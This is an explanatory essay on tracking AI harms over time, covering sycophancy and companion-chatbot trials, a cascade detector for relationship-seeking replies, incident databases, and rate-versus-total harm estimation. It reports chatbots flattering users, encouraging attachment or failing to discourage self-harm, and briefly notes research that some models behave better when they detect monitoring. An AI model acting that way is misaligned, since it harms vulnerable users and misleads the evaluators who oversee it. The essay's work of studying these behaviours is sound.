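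Some effects of repeated use appear early and then stay level. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as a chatbot's active affirmation of whatever the user thinks. In their three-week trial, 1,364 people either discussed personal dilemmas in 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They also became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted throughout the trial, apparently without growing.

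The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them or how humble they were about their own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which flattery could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. Still, checking individual replies would not reveal a fall in satisfaction like this one, because it concerns people who weren't in the conversation.

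### Following the system

Trials take weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, but it can check the chatbot's replies every day. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft for finding eight risk factors, which are behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot presents itself as a person by claiming consciousness, human experiences, a physical body or emotions. The others are encouraging attachment (for example, asking the user to stay because it would miss them), presenting itself as better than human relationships, promising to agree unconditionally and encouraging the user to violate someone else's privacy.

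The detector is a cascade, in which a test that needs little computation decides which replies get a test that needs more. Software first converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its content. For each risk factor, a simple statistical model uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the reply contains it. If the estimate passes a threshold, a large language model judges the reply three times against a written definition, and the detector flags the reply if at least two of the judgments find the risk factor. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the data they used for tuning.

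Akpinar and colleagues trained the first stage on about 47,000 artificial replies, then tested the cascade on replies that a person had labelled. Averaged over the eight factors, 86% of the cascade's flags were correct (precision 0.86), and it found 76% of true cases (recall 0.76). The cascade needed 73% fewer judgements from the language model than checking every reply for every factor. On a sample of ordinary chats, where the first stage rarely found anything suspicious, it needed 97% fewer.

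Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test set contained unusually many risky replies. If a detector finds 76% of risky replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 89% of its flags are correct when 10% of replies are risky, but only 28% are correct when 0.5% are risky. In the published figures for ordinary chats, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%, even though the cascade can only flag replies that the language model also flags. This difference seems too large to be explained by variation between repeated judgements, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how common these behaviours are.

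False alarms also build up as a company checks more replies, so if it counted any flag as a warning, it would mostly pick out its heaviest users. It would do better to compare the number of flags in a person's history with the number expected from errors alone.

To see how risk factors cluster, the researchers ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. These came from a study of chats with signs of delusional thinking, so they aren't typical of everyday use. When a factor appeared in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to appear in the next reply as in an average reply. The ratio was lowest for claims of emotion and highest for encouraging attachment. Different factors also tended to appear in the same reply.

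The clustering shows that risky replies concentrate in certain conversations, but not that conversations get worse as they go on. Suppose there are 100 equally long conversations. In 10 of them, a random 30% of replies claim emotions, and in the other 90 none do. The overall rate is 3%, but after one such reply, the chance that the next also claims emotions is 30%, even though no conversation is getting worse. To detect escalation, an evaluator should compare early and late replies within the same conversation. Studying harm over months would also require linking each user's separate conversations.

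### From risk factor to outcome

The detector measures a hazard rather than harm, and making it more accurate would not change that. It records that a chatbot told a user it would miss them, but not whether the user found this funny or cancelled dinner with a friend to keep talking. Akpinar and colleagues state that a detection is not evidence of harm to any user, and they leave the link between detections and users' outcomes to future work. Rismani and colleagues found that ethics measures generally lack this link.

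*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes close to what is needed. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to create five versions with different levels of relationship-seeking behavior, such as simulating emotions and claiming lived experience. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

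On a 100-point scale, people who used relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who used relationship-avoiding versions. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the sadness may not have built up steadily. People initially found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but this gap shrank to 4 points. After a month, these versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

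Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and was lower at the maximum, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. A detector that counts risk factors would presumably rate the most extreme version as more dangerous than the moderate one, even though people became more attached to the moderate one. A company that relied on the count could therefore reduce it while making its product more likely to produce attachment.

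An easy first step would be to run the Microsoft detector on the transcripts of this trial and see whether its counts predict who became attached. A stronger study would take a chatbot that already encourages attachment and give a random half of consenting users a version that does so less. This would be easier to justify than exposing users to an added suspected hazard. The researchers would choose outcomes in advance, such as dependence on the chatbot and contact with friends, and measure them at the start, every month for six months, and again some time after use stops. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

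If users of the altered version ended up better off, that would show that the behaviour contributes to harm. A further test of the detector would check whether its counts in the first month predict users' outcomes in the sixth month better than the users' condition at the start does. If they do, the counts could warn of harm months before a survey would.

### How far averages mislead

Even a well-designed trial can miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose a trial compares 1,000 people who use a chatbot with 1,000 who don't, and measures their well-being on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The chatbot lowers the scores of 20 users by 20 points each, enough to take someone from average well-being to very low well-being, and has no effect on the other 980. The chatbot group's average falls by 0.4 points, or 0.04 standard deviations. A trial of this size would detect an effect that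 small only about one time in seven.

Researchers can look for the people most affected, but the results so far are mixed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant average effect on people's social health after 21 days. With only 183 participants, the study would probably have missed an average effect as small as the fall in social satisfaction from sycophantic chatbots. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. They may be more susceptible, or people who see a chatbot as a person may be more willing to credit it with influence. In the sycophancy trial, by contrast, weak social ties, an agreeable personality and prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the main outcomes.

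Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated monitoring does. Researchers can reduce the risk by naming a few subgroups in advance and checking any surprising result in a new sample.

Researchers can also track how each person changes over time. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who missed the chatbot more as the weeks passed while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of developing dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Random fluctuations alone could produce a figure that high, because the researchers seem to have sorted people into four groups by whether each tendency rose or fell, and chance could put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the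 pattern. This estimate is uncertain, but it is far more useful to a company with a million such users than an average difference in sadness.

Personalisation makes averages even harder to interpret, because users of the same product may effectively be talking to different systems. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model adapted to their past conversations or to a survey about them sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. But in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking, giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference.

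### When people's view of harm changes

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors too often define harm for a whole demographic group and then treat the definition as fixed. Two people from the same background may disagree about whether a reply is insulting, and one person may change her mind. For instance, a user may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of dishes from her culture, but later find them reductive as she learns to recognise stereotyping. Asking users whether a system has harmed them seems the obvious way to deal with these differences.

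When complaints about a chatbot increase, its replies may have got worse, or its users may have become more sensitive to the fault. Suppose users rate 5% of replies as demeaning in January and 15% in July. An evaluator can separate the two causes by showing the same users a sample of January's replies again in July. If they now rate 12% of those as demeaning, 7 points of the increase come from a change in their standards and 3 from a change in the replies. The evaluator shouldn't dismiss the 7 points as error, because the users' later judgment may be the correct one, in which case the January audit understated the problem.

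Cha proposes letting users mark a harmful reply during a conversation, explain the harm if they wish, and revise the mark later. Users could also adopt or reject descriptions of harm written by others, so that nobody has to explain everything from scratch. The burden would still fall more heavily on people whose expectations differ most from the system's defaults, because they have to correct it more often and may have to reveal more about themselves to do so. If they get tired of this and stop, the number of reports falls and the system appears to improve. An evaluator could check for this by contacting a random sample of users who have stopped reporting.

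*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that long use of a system can reshape what a person feels and notices, so that she no longer sees what she has lost. The woman who stopped calling her friend may sincerely say that she is happier without her friend. She could still have suffered harm under the paper's definition, whereas Cha's paper deals with harms that users can identify themselves. An evaluator who relies entirely on what people say now would miss the harms that have changed them most, but one who never accepts a denial could find harm in anyone whose life has changed.

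One partial solution is to ask people at the start what they want. The woman might say that she hopes to see her friends every week and would worry if she stopped. Six months later, the evaluator can compare what she does with what she said, and ask whether she still agrees with her earlier answer. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar delayed outcomes, including regret and progress towards a person's goals. Regret is less dependable than progress here, because someone who no longer notices a loss won't regret it. The evaluator could also ask the friend, who has lost something whatever the woman now thinks.

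Somebody also has to review the whole history of conversations. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) suggests clinical supervision as a model. A therapist's supervisor reviews the work at regular intervals, watches for slow changes such as growing dependency, and has a procedure for acting on them. With the woman's consent, a reviewer could read her forty conversations in order and notice that the chatbot had never suggested calling her friend.

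## Telling more harm apart from more use

A reviewer can learn what happened to one woman by reading her conversations. An evaluator who wants to know whether chatbots harm more people this year than last has much less to go on, often just the number of incidents in a public database. That number mixes three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

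Suppose people have 1 million conversations with chatbots about a dangerous subject in one year. One in 1,000 does harm, and 2% of those harms reach the database, which adds 20 incidents. The next year there are 3 million conversations and only one in 2,000 does harm, but journalists have become more interested, so 4% of harms reach the database, which adds 60 incidents. The incident count tripled, even though the number of harms rose only by half, from 1,000 to 1,500, and the rate of harm per conversation halved.

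To separate the three, an evaluator needs an estimate of exposure (here, the number of conversations) and some idea of what the database misses.

### How incidents get into the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

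Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. Several articles about one event share one entry. Editors normally leave out failed benchmark tests and ordinary service outages. They classify a statistical disparity with no identifiable events as an "issue". The lender's ratio of 0.70 would therefore not count as an incident until somebody documented particular refusals.

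The date an incident enters a database is a poor guide to when the harm happened. The AI Incident Database (2026) gained 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, a rise of 36%. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election videos led him to search the local press there and work backwards. Another new entry concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Sorting entries by the date of the event avoids this problem, but recent months will then look safer than they were until the late reports arrive.

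The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a death can therefore add a second entry for that death.

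These rules produce very different numbers. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of roughly 29 a day. The AI Incident Database was adding fewer than two a day over the summer, although both probably draw on much of the same news. In early December, the hazards listed by the OECD included an investor's warning about human extinction, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars and two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The OECD also listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although it seems to be a hazard under the OECD's own definitions because bank staff stopped it before the victim lost any money.

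According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator is news coverage, so this share doesn't correct for growing use. If a wave of stories about AI companies' finances doubled the amount of AI news, the share would halve even though no one was safer.

### What the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe how a harm reaches a database as a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part and record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions.

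Small changes at each stage multiply. If half of the harms that reach each of six stages get through it, 1 in 64 ends up in the database. If 60% get through each stage the next year, about 1 in 21 does, and the count roughly triples with no change in the amount of harm.

Sudden and dramatic events are the most likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone would report. None of its incidents includes a child's own account. A low count is therefore least reassuring for harms that build up through repeated use.

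These biases change over time, so they distort comparisons between years more than a constant bias, which would affect both years equally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies two that have opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents as AI attracts more attention, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries since, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 may mix two methods.

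Counts are no better for comparing companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found 39 entries in the AI Incident Database with Tesla as the deployer and 20 with OpenAI. These counts don't show which company's products are more dangerous per use, because they don't account for the number of miles driven or conversations held. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present counts as safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure.

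The databases are more useful for showing that a type of harm happens at all and how it comes about. They can also give a minimum for the number of people harmed, which is at least the number of genuine, separate cases on record.

### A method for separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases in roughly this way. Their method compares two periods, usually consecutive years. It starts with a monitoring question that has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. For the welfare office, the question might be, "Among eligible applicants whose cases go through the software, how many does the office wrongly refuse per year?" To write the question, the analyst has to decide, for example, whether a late payment counts.

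The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the strongest available of three tiers of evidence. The first is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. The second is a combination of partial sources, with incident databases providing the minimum for harm. The third is a plausible range given by experts. If the experts can't agree, or if the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, the analyst abstains. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

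Dividing harm by exposure gives the rate of harm per use. The class depends on both the direction of this rate and the direction of exposure.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
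| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the present approach |
| Unclassifiable | One or both trends unclear | One or both trends unclear | Collect better data |

To show how uncertain the class is, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. A computer draws many random values from these ranges, classifies each draw and counts the results. It treats a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat. A final adjustment moves more weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend rises in some draws and falls in others.

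### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They define a risk event as a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

It was hard to judge the size of the problem from the databases. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these entries covered 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries that summarised a general pattern rather than an event. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025 remained.

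They therefore based their estimates on other sources, most importantly OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
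| Share of these users in the US | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms | Falling from about 75% to about 60% |
| Users with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% |
| Undesired responses | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

For January 2024, 18% of 140 million is about 25 million US users of ChatGPT. Dividing by ChatGPT's 75% share of traffic gives about 34 million users of all chatbots, and 0.15% of those is about 51,000 relevant conversations a week. Repeating this for every month and adding up the results gives the yearly figures.

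| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the class is mitigating. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Most of the unclassifiable weight comes from the final adjustment. Without it, the same inputs would give about 82% for mitigating, 4% for unclassifiable and 14% for escalating.

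### Checking the self-harm result

Mengesha and colleagues approximated the 60%, 20% and 8% from OpenAI's results on test conversations. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of such tests, compared with 77% for the previous version. It chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If, in both years, ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests, the true totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate would still fall by the same proportion.

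The size of that fall is also uncertain. A drop from 20% to 8% in October 2025 is a 60% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for actual use. A drop from 60% under the older GPT-4o model to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 found only 52% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians may have judged different conversations by different standards. If the rate had fallen by 52% from August onwards, to about 29%, the 2025 average would be about 0.43 and the total just over 5 million. The class would still be mitigating, but the improvement would be smaller and the total larger.

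The harm estimate is also the exposure estimate multiplied by these rates, so dividing harm by exposure only recovers the rates, such as the 60% for 2024. If the true number of conversations were double the estimate, the rate would stay the same. Yet the classifier draws harm and exposure independently, which lets an error in the number of users change the apparent harm per conversation. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the error in exposure, removing the shared part raises the weight on mitigating to about 80%. The published weights may therefore exaggerate the uncertainty due to errors in exposure. The more serious doubt is whether one company's figures are right and apply to its competitors, and an analyst can only guess how large an uncertainty factor to use for that.

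Mengesha and colleagues' analysis of self-driving cars doesn't have this problem, because its figures for harm and exposure come from separate sources. The US road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimates drawn from an industry association and the operator Waymo put the distance driven at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry, which the researchers estimated by averaging 49% and 68%. Even at 68%, which gives the fewest miles, the rate would be about 7.5. The weight on mitigating is 91%.

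In the self-harm case, the events counted are chatbot responses rather than injuries. A response that encourages someone to act counts the same as one that fails to discourage them, and the count doesn't show what the person did next. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The total also leaves out people a chatbot helped who would otherwise have talked to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would have to subtract the harm a system prevents.

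The average may also improve while outcomes for one group get worse. Most of the prominent deaths that people blame on a chatbot involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps. The largest such app, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. The calculation assumes that companion apps respond as well as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately.

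Yearly totals can also hide a spike, as the researchers acknowledge. On their assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week (60% of 51,000) received an undesired response in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, this reached roughly 150,000 a week in July, then fell to about 29,000 (8% of 365,000) by December. Because the yearly total rose by two-thirds, someone who saw only the yearly totals in January 2026 would think that the problem was still growing, when on these figures it had shrunk by about 80% since July. Quarterly estimates would have shown the decline, but they require companies to publish more often and to keep measuring in the same way. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with its past ones.

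### When to use the rate and when to use the total

A company that wants to know whether a safety update worked needs the rate of harm, because total harm can rise even after a good update if enough new users arrive. A school choosing between two chatbots also needs the rate, ideally for users the same age as its pupils.

A health service planning its crisis care needs to know the total. If one in every hundred people who receive an undesired response later needed emergency help, the published estimates would imply 24,000 such people in 2024 and 40,000 in 2025. The service would need more staff even though the average conversation had become safer. Companies would have had to cut the rate to 0.20, rather than 0.33, to keep the total at 2.4 million while conversations tripled.

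Some decisions need both figures. Suppose a company is about to offer its chatbot to 10 million more people. If 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation each week, that adds 780,000 conversations a year. At December's rate of 8%, about 62,000 of those conversations would receive an undesired response, but at the 2025 average of 33%, about 257,000 would. The company should use the December rate, because its new users will use the current model.

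The class name can mislead readers who need the total. If use and response rates stayed at their December 2025 levels throughout 2026, there would be about 19 million relevant conversations and 1.5 million undesired responses. That year would also be classed as mitigating, but this time the total would be falling. Mengesha and colleagues say that readers should always see the underlying estimates alongside the class, since a receding harm can still be large.

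### Cases the method could not classify

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three other cases. In the first, they asked how many large financial organisations suffer data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Verizon's yearly reports show breaches at large financial organisations falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data. None of the sources separates breaches by how far the attackers used AI. Exposure is even harder to measure, because it should include failed attacks, which attackers don't announce and organisations often deal with privately.

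Investment scams that use deepfakes pose a similar problem. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no matching figure for 2024. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of consumer fraud victims complain to an official body. The researchers think attempts are probably growing faster than victims, which would make the class mitigating, but they have no reliable count of attempts. The number of American internet users is known and stable, but it would be a poor substitute because it would not change if every user received ten times as many scams.

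In the last case, wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, exposure is easier to estimate than harm. The researchers extrapolate from older surveys that about 27% of US jurisdictions used the technology in 2024 and 32% in 2025, with wide margins of error. But they could not estimate how many people the police had wrongly arrested. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press. Federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who do most of this work. A rise in documented cases could therefore mean more errors, more searches or more lawyers who know what to look for. Police forces could help settle the question by publishing how many arrests began with a facial recognition match and how many of those arrests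 were of the wrong person.

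## The case for and against tracking harm over time

A police force that published its wrongful arrests every year would be tracking harm over time. So would a lender that followed up the applicants it refused. Both would have to pay for the work and collect information about people who may not want to give it. The argument that this is worth doing has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system does depends on the conditions it works in.
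2. Those conditions change between evaluations.
3. Evaluators can detect the change in time to act on it.
4. Acting on it prevents more harm than the monitoring costs or causes.

An evaluator has to check all four for the system in question, because each holds for some systems and fails for others.

### Whether harm changes between evaluations

Harm usually depends on the conditions of use, but some systems do harm wherever anyone uses them, such as an app made to produce realistic nude images of people without their consent. Measuring such an app's effects every quarter would add little. The European Union has instead banned these apps through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

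Conditions also change, though not always in ways that matter. In the study of surgery on US veterans, one of the accuracy gaps stayed stable for ten years, so 40 quarterly checks of that gap alone would have found no real change.

Nobody has settled how often to check a system for harm. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring with over 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants asked whether to re-evaluate systems on a fixed schedule or after particular events. An office that can't see every relevant event needs scheduled checks as well as those prompted by events.

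More frequent checks can prevent a lot of harm in principle. Suppose a welfare office makes 1,000 decisions a month, and its error rate starts at 8% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. If the office checks once a year and brings the rate back to 8%, about 72 extra people will receive wrong decisions that year. If it does this every quarter, about 18 will. But this assumes that a quarterly check can detect a rise of 0.3 points, which is much harder than detecting a rise of 1.2 points after a year.

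### How long a rare harm takes to detect

A standard formula gives the number of cases an evaluator needs in each of two periods to detect a change between them:

cases ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Detecting a rise from 8% to 9.2% takes about 8,600 cases in each period, while detecting a rise from 8% to 8.3% takes about 131,000. The welfare office handles 3,000 cases a quarter, so its quarterly checks would usually miss either rise.

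Serious harms tend to be much rarer than errors. Suppose a larger system makes 20,000 decisions a month, and the rate of some harm doubles.

| Old rate | New rate | Cases needed in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 3 to 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 1 year |

If the harm in the last row is eviction after a wrongful refusal, the evaluator compares a year with about 24 evictions to a year with about 47. About 24 extra households lose their homes while the evaluator collects the evidence. If the evaluator learns of evictions three months late, the result takes three months longer. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, collecting 235,000 cases would take nearly 20 years. A company that replaces its model every quarter would also have used four versions during the test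 year, and the result might not describe any of them well.

The wait is shorter if years of records have already established the old rate, because the evaluator then has to measure only the new one. An office that expects 10 evictions in 100,000 cases could raise an alarm at 16. The count would reach 16 about 5% of the time if nothing had changed, and 84% of the time if the rate had doubled. This test takes five months instead of a year. Larger increases take less time to detect. By the same formula, a tenfold rise takes roughly 11,000 cases, or just over two weeks. Sequential alarms also detect large increases quickly, but they can't make up for a shortage of events.

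Another option is to count something more common that comes before the harm. If the office wrongly refuses 1 applicant in 100, and 1 in 100 of those refusals ends in eviction, staff could detect a doubling of wrongful refusals within days if they re-decide enough cases. But evictions could also double because appeals had become slower, without any change in wrongful refusals, so the evaluator has to track several of the steps that lead to the harm.

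Investigators can also respond to serious harms without waiting for statistics. An investigator who finds that an outdated record led to one eviction can get that record corrected the same week and look for others like it. Mengesha and colleagues credit incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are rare and investigators study them one by one. Studying individual incidents can prevent similar ones, even though it doesn't show whether the rate of harm has changed.

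Tracking can realistically detect harm in time if the harm is common, if it increases suddenly and by a large amount, or if the product has millions of users, but not if a rare harm is rising slowly at a single welfare office.

### What monitoring costs

Even when an evaluator can detect a change, the benefit may be small. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the eviction rate doubles. A monitoring programme has an 80% chance of detecting this, allows the office to respond two years earlier than it otherwise would, and leads to a repair that removes half of the excess. The excess is two evictions a month, so on average the programme prevents

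0.2 × 0.8 × 24 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 4 evictions

Spending five minutes following up each of 235,000 applicants would take staff about 12 years of full-time work. The same people might well prevent more than four evictions by using that time to answer appeals faster. The programme would be much easier to defend if the harm were death and the follow-up came automatically from existing records.

Sampling in proportion to the stakes reduces the number of follow-ups needed. Suppose applicants without savings make up a tenth of cases but suffer 80% of the evictions. Their eviction rate is then 8 in 10,000, and detecting a doubling takes about 29,000 follow-ups instead of 235,000. It isn't any quicker, though, because only 2,000 such people apply each month, so collecting the evidence takes nearly 15 months. The office should also follow up a small random sample of everyone else, because it may be wrong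 about who is at risk.

Small organisations find it hardest to track harm over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they were running, and only 9% of small firms did. Cost is a likely reason, but having few cases to study is also a problem. An office that makes 200 decisions a month would need 98 years to collect 235,000 cases.

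A supplier that pooled the records of 1,000 such offices would need five weeks. Suppliers are therefore better placed than small deployers (the organisations that use a system) to monitor rare harms. But pooling can hide a change at a single office. If one office's eviction rate rose tenfold, the pooled rate would rise by less than 1%. Small offices therefore still need some check of their own, even if it is only a person who reads the complaints.

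### Surveillance, false alarms and gaming

To find out whether a chatbot harms people over months, somebody has to link each user's conversations and learn how that user is doing. Those conversations may contain things the user would not tell anyone else. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Companies can release only totals, or remove names from the records, but the times and details of someone's activity may still identify them. People who suspect that someone is reading may also stop asking for help, in which case the monitoring itself would harm them.

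Checking for discrimination also requires sensitive data. The Dutch tax authority broke the law by using nationality as a risk indicator, yet an evaluator would need to know parents' nationality to measure the effect. The European Union's Omnibus lets organisations use data such as ethnicity and health to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

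These conditions protect people but make harm harder to track. An outside evaluator probably can't check an organisation's figures against the individual records. The organisation may also have to collect the data again to find out whether the bias has come back. It can at least keep the totals for each group to compare with the new figures.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose an office tests 50 indicators a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It will get about 30 false alarms a year. If the system deteriorates once a year and the office has an 80% chance of noticing, only about one alarm in 40 is real. Staff who investigate the first dozen and find nothing will reasonably start to ignore them. Solozobov warns that alarms about harmless changes in data erode trust in this way and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

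The office could act only on alarms that recur in fresh data the next month. That would cut false alarms to about one or two a year, and about three in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. But a real harm would continue for another month before anyone acted, and the chance of acting on it would fall from 80% to 64%. If the harm is irreversible, the office might prefer to accept more false alarms.

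Gaming is harder to deal with. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers judge a welfare office by its number of complaints, the office can lower that number by correcting mistakes or by making the complaint form hard to find. Some AI models could also distort the results by behaving better when they detect monitoring, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

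Records that the office doesn't control, such as a court's list of evictions, are harder to game. Outsiders can also re-decide a random sample of cases without telling the office in advance which ones. Participants also worried about the streetlight effect, in which people look where the data are rather than where the problem is. For example, a company can easily count its chatbot's replies every day, but it knows almost nothing about whether its users have stopped calling their friends.

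### Comparability and early release

An evaluator who keeps improving a measure can lose the ability to compare one year with the next. Suppose an office reports 10 harms one year, then starts counting late payments as harms and reports 25 the next. Nobody can tell from these figures whether anything got worse, but keeping the old definition would mean continuing to ignore late payments.

The usual way to keep results comparable over time is a fixed core protocol, a few measures that evaluators take the same way every time, alongside others they can change. If they have to change a core measure, they can run both versions for a year. Suppose an evaluation counts 10 harms in the first year and 25 in the second, after the definition of harm has changed. If the old definition gives 12 harms in the second year, the rise from 10 to 12 could easily be chance, and the other 13 come from the new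 definition. Core measures can also become less informative over time, for instance when a fixed set of test questions for chatbots turns up in the data that companies use to train their models.

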